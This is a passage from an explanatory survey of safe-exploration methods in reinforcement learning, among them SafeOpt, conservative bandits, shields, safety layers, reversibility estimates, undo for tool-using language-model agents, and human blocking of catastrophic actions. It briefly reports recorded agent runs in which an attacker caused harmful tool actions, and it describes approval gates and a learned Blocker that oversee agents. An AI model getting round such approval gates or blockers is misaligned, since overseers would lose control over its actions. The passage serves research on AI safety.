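*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options, such as the settings of a nerve stimulator. Each trial gives a noisy score, and the true score of every option SafeOpt tries must be at least a set threshold h. Trying an option doesn't change any option's true score, so the algorithm needs no transition model.

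It does need a seed set, which contains at least one option that people already know is safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between two options. SafeOpt adds an option x′ to its safe set if some option x already in the set satisfies

lower(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where lower(x) is the lowest plausible score of x given the data, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two options.

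Suppose a machine has one dial that runs from 0 to 12, its score must not fall below 2, and L is 1. The designers know that setting 5 is safe, and a trial there gives a score of 4. If measurements are exact, the machine has 2 points to spare and can lose at most 1 point per unit, so every setting from 3 to 7 is safe. To the left of 5, the true score falls by half a point per unit and reaches the threshold at setting 1. The learner doesn't know this, and it moves left as follows:

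- At setting 3 the score is 3, so settings down to 2 are safe.
- At setting 2 the score is 2.5, so settings down to 1.5 are safe.
- At setting 1.5 the score is 2.25, so settings down to 1.25 are safe.

Each trial halves the distance to the edge, and the learner never crosses it. With L = 2, the first trial would have shown only that settings down to 4 are safe, and each trial would have covered only a quarter of the remaining distance.

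Noise stops the expansion earlier. If the lowest plausible score is always 0.25 points below the true one, the safe set stops growing at setting 1.5, where the true score is 0.25 points above the safety limit. The settings between 1 and 1.5 are also safe, but the learner cannot confirm that they are.

SafeOpt gets its plausible scores from a Gaussian process, the type of statistical model that Heim and colleagues used for their safety measure. It then picks from two groups of options within the safe set, those that might be the best and those that would enlarge the set if they scored well, and tries the one whose score is most uncertain. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) notes that with a single dial, the safe set is always an interval and only its two ends can enlarge it. A simpler method that always tried the most promising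 safe option sometimes got stuck, because it never tried low-scoring options at the edge that would have enlarged the set to include better ones.

Sui and colleagues proved that every trial is safe and that SafeOpt eventually finds an option close to the best one it can safely reach, both with a high probability chosen in advance. They tested it on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi*, and its first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. An ordinary algorithm's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. On these ratings and on data from spinal stimulation in injured rats, SafeOpt did choose unsafe options, but very rarely.

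Engineers have used the method on real machines. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted it to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended it to several safety constraints at once.

### Spending only a surplus

SafeOpt requires every trial to be safe, but sometimes it is enough that the learner's total reward never falls far behind what a fallback policy would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

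Let μ₀ be the average reward of the default option and α the share of that reward the company can tolerate losing. After every round t, the learner's total expected reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t. The learner can risk anything above that minimum on exploration.

If the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, the learner has to average at least 0.45. Each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried option might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the learner plays the default for nine rounds before its first experiment. Once it has enough data to be confident that the new option earns at least 0.4, each further trial uses at most 0.05, which one default round replaces. If the new option earns at least 0.45, trying it uses none of the budget.

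Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option with the highest plausible reward, then checks whether the budget would stay positive even if all the options did as badly as the data allow. If not, it plays the default. With K alternatives and n rounds, its regret is at most about

√(Kn) + K / (αμ₀)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For K = 4, n = 10,000 and the figures above, that is 200 + 80 = 280. A cruder method, which first saves enough to cover all its later exploration, has a regret of about √(Kn) / (αμ₀), or 4,000. Tightening α to 0.01 raises the 280 to 1,000. Wu and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the extra term. Not knowing μ₀ in advance makes little difference, since the learner can estimate it along the way.

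The budget limits the total loss, so it allows individual bad trials. As Liaw and Plaut point out, it also requires a limit on the loss from any one trial. In this setting, rewards average between 0 and 1. If a trial might lose 1,000 points, the learner would first have to play the default for about 20,000 rounds, and if the possible loss had no limit, the learner could never experiment.

A company can shorten the wait with money from elsewhere. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) adds an outside reserve to the budget. With a reserve of 4.5, the learner in the example could begin with ten experiments.

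Problems with states are harder because an experiment can leave the learner in a state where the default policy does badly. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the default policy from such a state may not rebuild the budget immediately.

### How slack affects the speed of learning

A learner that must keep a constraint cost under a limit in every episode can do so if it starts with a policy whose cost is below the limit. The difference between that policy's cost and the limit, called the slack, determines how much the learner can experiment.

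*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives a model-based algorithm of this kind. Because the rewards and costs of rarely tried actions are uncertain, it uses high estimates of both, and the high reward estimates encourage exploration. In each episode it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit.

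At first the learner has so little data that its pessimistic estimate of even the safe policy's cost exceeds the limit. It therefore runs only that policy until the estimate drops below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit. If the limit is 3 and the safe policy costs 1, the midpoint is 2, so the estimate can be up to 1 too high. If the safe policy costs 2.8, the midpoint is 2.9 and the estimate can be only 0.1 too high, so the learner needs about 100 times as much data before it can try other policies. The main term of its regret over N episodes is proportional to √N / slack, where slack is the limit minus the safe policy's cost, so it is ten times as large in the second case.

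With high probability, this learner never runs a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit, although individual episodes can still exceed it. If the designers know the lowest achievable cost but have no policy that achieves it, a second algorithm keeps the total excess below a fixed amount, however long the run. In that total, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

The data needed to meet a strict limit grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is the slack of the safest policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

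A learner can, however, start with little slack and safely look for more. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts from a policy with slack d and first searches for a safer one, while staying within the constraints in every episode. If the largest slack any policy has is ρ, the algorithm's regret over T episodes is about √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. For T = 10,000, d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, this is 200 + 40 = 240. Keeping the original policy as the fallback would give about √T/d, or 2,000. The paper also proves that no safe algorithm can achieve substantially lower regret than √T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

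If no policy has any slack in meeting the constraints, even a small error can violate them. The algorithm in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) still learns in this case, but its total constraint violation can grow with the square root of the number of episodes.

### Abstaining in unfamiliar situations

Liaw and Plaut's agent, described earlier, has the simplest fallback, doing nothing and earning 0. Otherwise it commits to a policy known to work only in one familiar situation, the origin. Their algorithm assumes inputs come independently from a fixed distribution.

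For a run of T rounds, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T. For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8.
2. It divides the region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of values in each input.
3. If an input falls outside the region, it abstains.
4. If an input falls inside, it commits, unless earlier results in the same bin already show that committing there loses points on average. In that case it abstains in that bin for the rest of the run.

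The agent therefore tries every new bin it encounters in the trusted region. This is safe only in that the loss is limited. The expected reward is positive at the origin and falls by at most L per unit of distance, so with L = 1 and a million rounds, one commitment can lose about 14 points on average. Liaw and Plaut accept such mistakes as bad but not catastrophic.

The expected regret is at most a constant times

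(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · p

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and p is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining there. If 1% of inputs fall outside, it misses at most 10,000 points in a million rounds. For any fixed distribution, p shrinks to zero as T grows, so the average regret per round does too.

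The first term grows exponentially with n, because the agent has to learn about each bin separately. In a run of a million rounds, the trusted region has about 2,800 bins if inputs have one dimension, 600,000 if they have two, and 44 million if they have three. With three dimensions, the agent can't visit most bins even once. Liaw and Plaut say the result is most meaningful in low dimensions, which excludes camera images. Even in one dimension, with L + σ² = 1, the guarantee is useful only for runs longer than a million rounds. At a million rounds, (ln T)² is about 191 and the first term is about 1.9 million, which is more than the agent could lose by abstaining every time.

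### Small changes to a safe policy

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) starts from a policy that is robust but not very good. Its algorithm, PI-SRL, first copies this policy by storing states and the action the policy took in each. It then makes small random changes to the stored actions and keeps those that lead to good episodes. If the agent reaches a state too far from every stored one, the original policy takes over. García and Fernández tested the algorithm on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a simulated business.

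The size of the random changes determines the risk. Suppose the safe policy sets a control to 0.50, the machine fails if the control exceeds 0.60, and the changes follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the chance of a failure in 1,000 actions is about 0.03%. With 0.03, it is about 35%. The designers therefore need some idea of how much error the machine tolerates, and the original policy doesn't provide this information.

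The fallback policy may also fail to rescue the agent. A policy that flies a helicopter safely along its usual path may never have had to recover from a steep tilt. It is a reliable fallback only if it can recover from the states reached through random changes during exploration.

### Shields

A shield is a separate component that checks each action before the agent takes it. The learner can be model-free, since the shield contains the knowledge of what is dangerous.

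Suppose a robot can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres to stop. The shield only allows actions that leave the robot able to stop before it reaches a wall. If the wall is 2.5 metres away and the learner chooses to continue at the same speed for half a second, the shield calculates that only 1.5 metres would remain, less than the 2 metres the robot needs to stop. It rejects the action and brakes instead, so the robot avoids the wall even if the learner has never experienced a collision.

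*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), describes three ways a shield can keep actions safe. It can replace a rejected action with a safe one, often from a fallback controller, change it just enough to make it safe, or let the learner choose only from safe actions. In tests on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, all three methods prevented every violation, and replacement gave the best performance on average. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened improved learning further.

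Shields of this kind need a model of the system, but no record of earlier failures. The model can be much simpler than the real system, as long as it covers everything the system might do that affects safety. The shield may then reject safe actions, but it never accepts a dangerous one. If the floor is wet and the robot slows down by only 0.7 metres per second every second, it needs nearly 2.9 metres to stop, and it hits the wall despite the shield because the model assumed stronger braking. A correct model would have used the braking power on the worst floor the robot could encounter.

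Designers who have a safe policy but no model can train a classifier to detect when to switch to it. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) did this in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*. They first ran an agent for 4,000 episodes in a small practice grid, where collisions with a moving obstacle did no harm, and used these episodes to train a classifier to recognise states from which the agent might collide within two moves. In new grids, Q-learning and SARSA agents explored freely until the classifier flagged a state, and then followed a fixed rule for avoiding the obstacle. The classifier was right 92% of the time. The agents had far fewer collisions than with ordinary exploration, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will have none.

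### A safety layer with a formula

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn the check from data and correct unsafe actions with a formula. Their method is for physical systems with measurable limits, such as the temperature in a data centre. It doesn't learn a full transition model, only how the next action changes each safety measurement:

next measurement ≈ c + g · a

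Here c is the current measurement, a is the action as a list of numbers, and g is a list of sensitivities that a small neural network calculates from the current state. The product g · a multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the policy proposes action a and the limit is C, the safety layer calculates

λ = max(0, (g · a + c − C) / (g · g))

and the agent takes the action a − λg, which is the smallest change that keeps the predicted measurement within the limit.

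Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, the sensitivities are (2, 1) and the policy proposes (1, 1). The predicted temperature is 24 + 2 + 1 = 27. The formula gives λ = (3 + 24 − 25) / 5 = 0.4, so the corrected action is (1 − 0.8, 1 − 0.4) = (0.2, 0.6). The predicted temperature is then 24 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 25, which is at the limit.

The formula is exact only if the action risks breaking at most one limit at a time. The system must also react within a step or a few steps, because the layer predicts only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues handled this by setting stricter limits than necessary. In a task where a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, the layer started correcting at 0.1 and 0.9.

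The network for each task learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions, which ended if the agent broke a limit. Breaking a limit does no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine somebody would have to stop each episode in time. Operators of existing systems may already have suitable records, and the method doesn't require knowing which policy produced them. But the records need variety. Training on data with a new random action at every step made the network's predictions less accurate than training on data with one fixed action per episode, but it produced a better safety layer.

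Researchers trained agents ten times on each of four simulated tasks and ran a test episode after each training episode. In these tests, agents with a safety layer never broke a limit. Agents that were instead penalised near the limits broke them in a large share of test episodes, at every penalty distance the researchers chose. The layer also helped the agents learn, and in the two spaceship tasks only agents with it learned to reach the target. Krasowski and colleagues still class the method as having probabilistic guarantees, because a learned prediction can be wrong.

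### Safe regions out of reach

A learner that expands from a safe start can't cross a dangerous gap. Suppose the score is 2 at setting 7, drops below 2 between 7 and 8, and then rises to 6 at setting 12, the highest score on the dial. SafeOpt can reach setting 7 but never 12. A score on the left of the gap that was high enough to show that setting 9 was safe would also show that every setting in between was safe, and some of them aren't.

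More trials don't help the learner cross the gap. Sui and colleagues define the reachable set as every setting a learner could confirm as safe, step by step, if it knew the scores to within a given error. No algorithm with that error can confirm that a setting outside the set is safe, so they compare SafeOpt only with the best setting inside it. The designers could add a second safe setting beyond the gap, but they would already have to know of one.

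Conservative bandits don't have this problem, because they can try any option once their budget covers the worst result. But a shielded robot never reaches a better part of a building if the only way there leads through a room that the shield treats as dangerous.

### Wrong constants and wrong fallbacks

Above setting 5 on the dial, the score falls by one point per unit. If the designers believe L is 0.5, the first trial appears to show that all settings up to 9 are safe. SafeOpt may then try 7.5, in the middle of the gap, on its next trial.

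*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) identifies a less obvious source of error, which is that SafeOpt's confidence intervals depend on a bound on the function's complexity, roughly how strongly it fluctuates. Nobody has a practical way to determine this bound for a real machine, and every implementation known to Fiedler and colleagues replaced the correct calculation with a rule of thumb. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function with a complexity of 10, with a target of at most 100 failed runs, or 1%.

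| How SafeOpt set the width of its intervals | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (a fixed factor of 2) | 2,862 |
| Correct formula with a complexity of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Correct formula with the true complexity of 10 | 0 |

An incorrect fallback can do even more harm, because the learner relies on it most at the beginning. Suppose the fallback policy is thought to have a cost of 1, but its true cost is 3.2 and the limit is 3. The algorithm that treats reward and cost in opposite ways starts by running this policy repeatedly, and exceeds the limit in each of those episodes.

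### The knowledge engineers already have

One reply is that engineers often have the knowledge these methods need. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) states that the Lipschitz constant of a safety constraint is known in many cases, even when the constraint is not. A company that has used the same website for years knows what the site earns, and a manufacturer can measure how quickly its robot brakes.

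Fiedler and colleagues used this argument to design a safer version of SafeOpt. It needs only a safe start, a Lipschitz constant and a limit E on the measurement error, and it considers x′ safe if

measured score at x − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Engineers can interpret both numbers. L describes how sensitive the machine is to its settings, and E describes how inaccurate the sensor can be. If both are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not only with high probability. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe option to try, but an error in it can no longer cause an unsafe trial. However, the algorithm loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable option.

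Engineers who are unsure of L can choose a large value, but this can slow learning almost to a stop. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) warns that a worst-case constant fixed in advance is typically so large that it prevents the safe set from expanding. On the dial, L = 20 would extend the safe set by only 0.1 after the first trial, compared with 2 for L = 1. The learner can't solve this by estimating L from its own trials, because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, those trials would already have to be safe.

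## Can a learner keep to actions that can be undone?

Methods that start from safe behaviour need some limit on how bad a new action could be. An agent that can undo an action needs to know less beforehand. Someone who doesn't know what a switch controls can flip it, see what happens and flip it back, without having to predict the result. Theorists rely on the same idea when they assume that a learner can recover from any mistake. Real environments often don't allow such recovery, so the learner has to choose actions that keep it possible.

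### Exploring within reach of home

A novice with a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down and tries again, always staying low enough to land safely by switching it off. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this habit into a rule. The agent has a home state, and somebody may recall it at any moment. An exploration policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

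P(agent gets home, following π_o until the recall and π_r afterwards) ≥ δ

The designers choose δ. If they set it to 0.98, the helicopter must have at least a 98% chance of landing safely whenever the experiment ends. If each of 50 separate flights carried the full 2% risk this allows, the chance that all 50 would land safely would be 36%.

To calculate the probability of return, the agent needs a probability for each possible transition model, so the method is model-based. The agent can't simplify the calculation by averaging these models into one. Suppose the only way home is through a gate that either opens on every push or never opens, and the agent considers both equally likely. Its chance of getting home is 50%. In the averaged model, each push works half the time, so the chance that at least one of ten pushes opens the gate is 99.9%.

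Knowing that a way home exists isn't enough either. If one of two corridors leads home and the other into a pit, an agent that can't tell them apart has only a 50% chance of getting home.

The agent also has to learn about places before it enters them. In Moldovan and Abbeel's test grid, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. In one example, moving east would reveal a lot of new ground, but the way back crosses an unseen square, and one of that square's five possible heights would block the agent. The chance of return is therefore 80%, so the agent does not go if δ = 1 but does if δ is low enough.

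Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm instead uses a lower bound on the chance of return. Every policy it accepts is δ-safe if the agent's belief is sound, but it rejects some safe policies.

They simulated a rover exploring an area of Mars 2 km long and 1 km wide for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Its initial belief about the terrain came from a spacecraft's height measurements. The table shows how much the rover learned, measured by the drop in the entropy (uncertainty) of its height map.

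| Required chance of return | Drop in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore improved exploration here, but too much slowed it, and the rover could not explore at all with δ = 1.

A learner that can always return may still take an unsafe route. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared checking for safety, checking for a way back, and checking for both on a smaller patch of Martian terrain. The rover that checked only for safety soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. The rover that checked only for a way back did not rule out any place, because its model treated every place as reachable. The rover that checked for both explored over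 80% of the area it could safely reach.

### A second policy that returns to the start

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent needs a belief about the terrain before it sets out. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) replaces this belief with a learned skill. Its agent alternates between a forward policy, which is rewarded for the task, and a reset policy, which is rewarded for getting back to the start.

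Before each forward action, the agent checks the action's value under the reset policy. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the value is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. The check works like a safety critic that estimates the chance of a successful reset instead of the risk of failure.

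Suppose a robot arm is pushing a puck near the edge of its workspace. It estimates a 0.9 probability that it can bring the puck back after a short push and 0.3 after a long one. With a threshold of 0.4, it can make the short push, but if the forward policy selects the long one, the reset policy takes over and brings the puck back. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check and the agent can explore further.

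The agent can still get stuck, and then a person has to reset it manually. An attempt to return can fail even when there is a way back, because the reset policy may not have learned it yet. The agent therefore asks for a manual reset only after a set number of failed attempts.

In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary learning but eventually earned the same reward with half the manual resets. The difference was larger for a simulated cheetah running on a 14-metre cliff, which needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned much more reward because it spent less time stuck after falls.

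The check depends on good estimates for unfamiliar actions. Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 value networks with different starting weights and usually stopped the forward policy if any gave a value below the threshold. With only one network, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

The paper acknowledges that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. Designers also have to define what counts as being back at the start. This was easy in the experiments because a simulator gives the exact state, but a real robot has to infer it from noisy sensors.

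### Which of two states comes first

A broken vase always comes after a whole one. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues used this kind of regularity to estimate reversibility from recordings of an agent's behaviour, without labels from people. For two states s and s′, they consider every pair made up of one visit to each. The precedence of s over s′ is

ψ = N(s before s′) / [N(s before s′) + N(s′ before s)]

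where N is the expected number of pairs in that order. A value near 1 means that s′ almost never comes before s, so there is probably no way back from s′ to s. A value near 0.5 means that both orders are about equally common, which suggests that the agent can go either way.

Suppose a recording shows a lamp on, off, on, off and on again. "On" comes before "off" in three of the six pairs, so the precedence is 3/6 = 0.5. If a vase appears whole three times and then broken twice, "whole" comes first in all six pairs and the precedence is 1.

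The score depends on what the agent happened to do. If the lamp recording ends one step earlier, the precedence is 3/4, although the lamp works the same way. A robot that closes a door at the end of every run and never opens it gets a score of 1 for the door, as it would for a broken vase.

When there are too many states to count, a neural network learns to predict which of two observations from the same recording came first. The agent can then subtract a penalty from its reward for moves that look irreversible, or reject such moves before making them. In simple tests, these agents balanced a pole without failing and crossed a lawn without trampling the grass. The penalty also helped an agent learn Sokoban, where some pushes can't be undone.

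The method doesn't need anyone to label failures, but the recordings have to contain some. The network that rejected actions learned from an agent that moved at random, so that agent had already made the mistakes the later one avoided. If no vase breaks in the recordings, they contain no pair of a whole and a broken vase, and so no evidence that breaking one is irreversible.

### Learning from a few labels

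A person can often see at once that a robot is stuck, but checking every state would take far too long. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) reduces the work with binary search. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, meaning one it can't get back from without help, every later state is also irreversible until the next reset, so the person only has to check enough states to find where the irreversible ones begin.

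The labeller therefore only has to find the first irreversible state. In a recording of 1,000 states, the labeller first checks whether the agent could still get back from state 500. If so, the labeller checks state 750 next, and otherwise state 250. Labelling the whole recording this way takes about ten checks.

The learner gives any action that leads to an irreversible state the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

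where R_min is the lowest possible reward and ε is a small extra penalty. With R_min = 0, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this value is −100, while an agent that never gets stuck always has a value of at least 0. A classifier trained on the labels predicts whether new states are reversible. When it puts the probability below 0.5, the agent asks for a reset, and the person who carries out the reset also labels the new data.

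In a simulated maze with trenches, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. Putting a mug in place took 1,021 labels and about 80 resets, and inserting a peg took 2,083 labels and about 124 resets. This is roughly one reset every 25,000 steps. A simulated cheetah that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets over 3 million steps.

Xie and colleagues expected these failures, because an agent that doesn't know where the irreversible states are will inevitably enter some of them. In the maze, they used the failures to give the classifier more varied examples. Once the classifier detected that the agent was stuck, the agent moved at random for the rest of the episode, which considerably improved learning. A real robot that moved at random while stuck could damage itself further.

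### Undoing a fall

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, gave a Q-learning agent an undo operation and tested it on the cliff grid. The agent also keeps an estimate Φ(s, a) of the probability that it will return to state s within K steps of taking action a there. After each attempt, it updates the estimate:

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Φ(s, a) + α · y

Here y is 1 if the agent returned in time and 0 if not. With α = 0.01, one return raises an estimate from 0.1 to 0.109. The agent subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from its reward, so moves that seem hard to reverse get a lower reward. On the cliff grid, K = 2 and λ = 0.6 worked best.

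In an operation called rollback, the agent returns to the state it was in before a move if the Q-learning target is no higher than three times the current action value. Values in this grid are negative, so the agent undoes a move when the result is at least three times as bad as expected. Sorstkins and colleagues started all values at −1 and used γ = 0.99. With Φ = 0.1, the first ordinary move has a target of −1 − 0.54 − 0.99 = −2.53, which is above the threshold of −3, so the move stands. A fall has a target of −101.53, so the agent undoes it.

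The table gives averages per episode over 100,000 episodes.

| Agent | Falls | Reward | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2.209 | −399.8 | none |
| Reversibility estimate only | 2.378 | −427.5 | none |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 2.4 |
| Both | 0.004 | −179.8 | 3.4 |

Combining rollback with the reversibility estimate reduced falls by over 99.8%, but all of the improvement came from rollback. The reversibility estimate alone did slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning.

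The reduction also depends on what counts as a fall. The algorithm observes the reward before it decides whether to roll back, so the agent has already gone over the edge when it undoes the move. The published averages exclude moves that were rolled back. With both parts, an episode lasted 182.9 steps on average, of which 3.4 ended in a rollback. The other 179.5 steps, at 1 point each, and the penalty for 0.0037 falls account for the whole loss of 179.8 points.

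A second test, in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, shows the same pattern. Ordinary Q-learning made about 110 illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode. The combined method reduced this to 0.07 but used about 111 rollbacks, which suggests that the agent kept attempting illegal moves almost as often and then undid them.

A simulator can restore the previous state exactly. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes this ability and that real systems may not have it. A real system can't, by definition, be restored after an irreversible event, such as a robot falling off a ledge it can't climb back onto.

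### Sorting software actions in advance

Actions can more often be undone in software. Some agents use a language model to choose actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, and carry them out through interfaces called tools. Designers know roughly what each tool does, so they can classify its actions by whether they can be undone before an agent tries them.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by whether they can be undone. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. For example, an agent can delete a file it has created. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can make the result acceptable. Irreversible actions include settling a payment and deleting the only copy of some data.

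They tested the classes on agents whose users changed their instructions partway through a task. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for what it can from that point on, and continues. In 1,008 runs that compared several methods, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for restarting from the beginning. It discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps, compared with 11.4 for a restart. The tools were simulated, and the test measured quality and lost work after a change of plan, not whether the method prevents harm.

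*POLAR* (2026), by Kang and colleagues, describes a system that scores each proposed action by searching for other actions that would reverse it. An exact inverse receives a weight w between 0 and 1. An action that only compensates receives w · (1 − loss), so a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 give 0.72. An action with an external side effect that nothing can reverse scores 0. The system rejects actions whose score is too low.

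In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 real tools on a scale from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. By default, the agent must ask a person before taking any action rated R2 or higher, and it treats unknown tools as R4. Many of the ratings are open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with help from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest were higher.

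They also applied the scheme to 2,158 recorded runs of software agents. In 29 of these, an attacker had caused a harmful action that the researchers could identify. The scheme would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data would have required it for 18. The difference arose entirely because the scheme treats web requests as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the scheme would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

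Their recovery tests show why a label on a tool isn't enough. Restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the original text but erased any changes somebody else had made since. Merging the versions automatically preserved those changes if they were in a different paragraph, but not if both edits affected the same line. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody else had added. An action that is reversible at first can therefore stop being reversible once other people build on its result.

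### Necessary steps and temporary harm

Some tasks require irreversible actions. Amodei and colleagues' office-cleaning robot has to destroy rubbish, and a robot that cuts fabric can't undo its cuts. *Leave no Trace* assumes that the agent can return from at least one successful outcome, and Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy never enters an irreversible state. These assumptions suit a robot that practises moving a mug, but they rule out cutting fabric.

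Designers can arrange a task so that irreversible steps come last, as Zhai and colleagues suggest, which leaves more time to notice mistakes. But when the agent reaches such a step, it can't tell whether the step is right just because it could undo the earlier ones. The cleaning robot, for example, still has to know whether an object is a wrapper or a phone.

Reversible actions can also do harm. A fall in the cliff grid is reversible, but the learner still loses 100 points. A program that cuts the power to a hospital ward can switch it back on ten minutes later, but a patient may already have died by then. Waghmare and Sufi make the same point about compensable actions, which can hurt people before any compensation takes place.

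An agent can miss irreversible harm if its description of the state leaves that harm out. A robot arm that checks only its own position will register a safe return even if it hit somebody on the way. Similarly, an agent that publishes a private file by mistake can delete it and restore every setting, but it can't make people forget what they read.

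## When should the learner ask a human for help?

A person can often see that an action would be disastrous before a learner tries it. If that person can step in, the learner doesn't have to fail in order to learn that the action is bad, and it doesn't need a way to recover. But people are too slow and expensive to check every one of the millions of actions a program may learn from, so somebody has to decide which ones a person should see.

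### A human who blocks every disaster

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) began by having a person check every action the agent proposed and either allow it or replace it with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked proposal. The method works with any learning algorithm because the person stands between the agent and its environment and doesn't change anything inside the agent.

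Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million moves, so the researchers recorded each proposed action with the person's decision and trained a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. Once the Blocker did well on decisions held out from its training, the person stopped watching and the Blocker checked every action.

They tested the method on three Atari games. These games have no real catastrophes, so they chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. A person watched for the first 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

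| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame |

Agents that nobody watched caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. Blocking made deaths 50 times rarer but still allowed about 100 per million frames.

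The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the paddle can always move up just before it enters the forbidden zone, so the person overseeing the learner needed no skill at the game. Blocking the last move may not prevent the loss of a point, however, because the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

The researchers also deliberately made the Blocker overcautious. It scores each action and blocks any whose score is above a threshold, which can start very low and be raised until the agent can learn the game. In Pong, the same Blocker stopped every catastrophe for several other agents, including one previously trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

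### Agents that only paid a penalty

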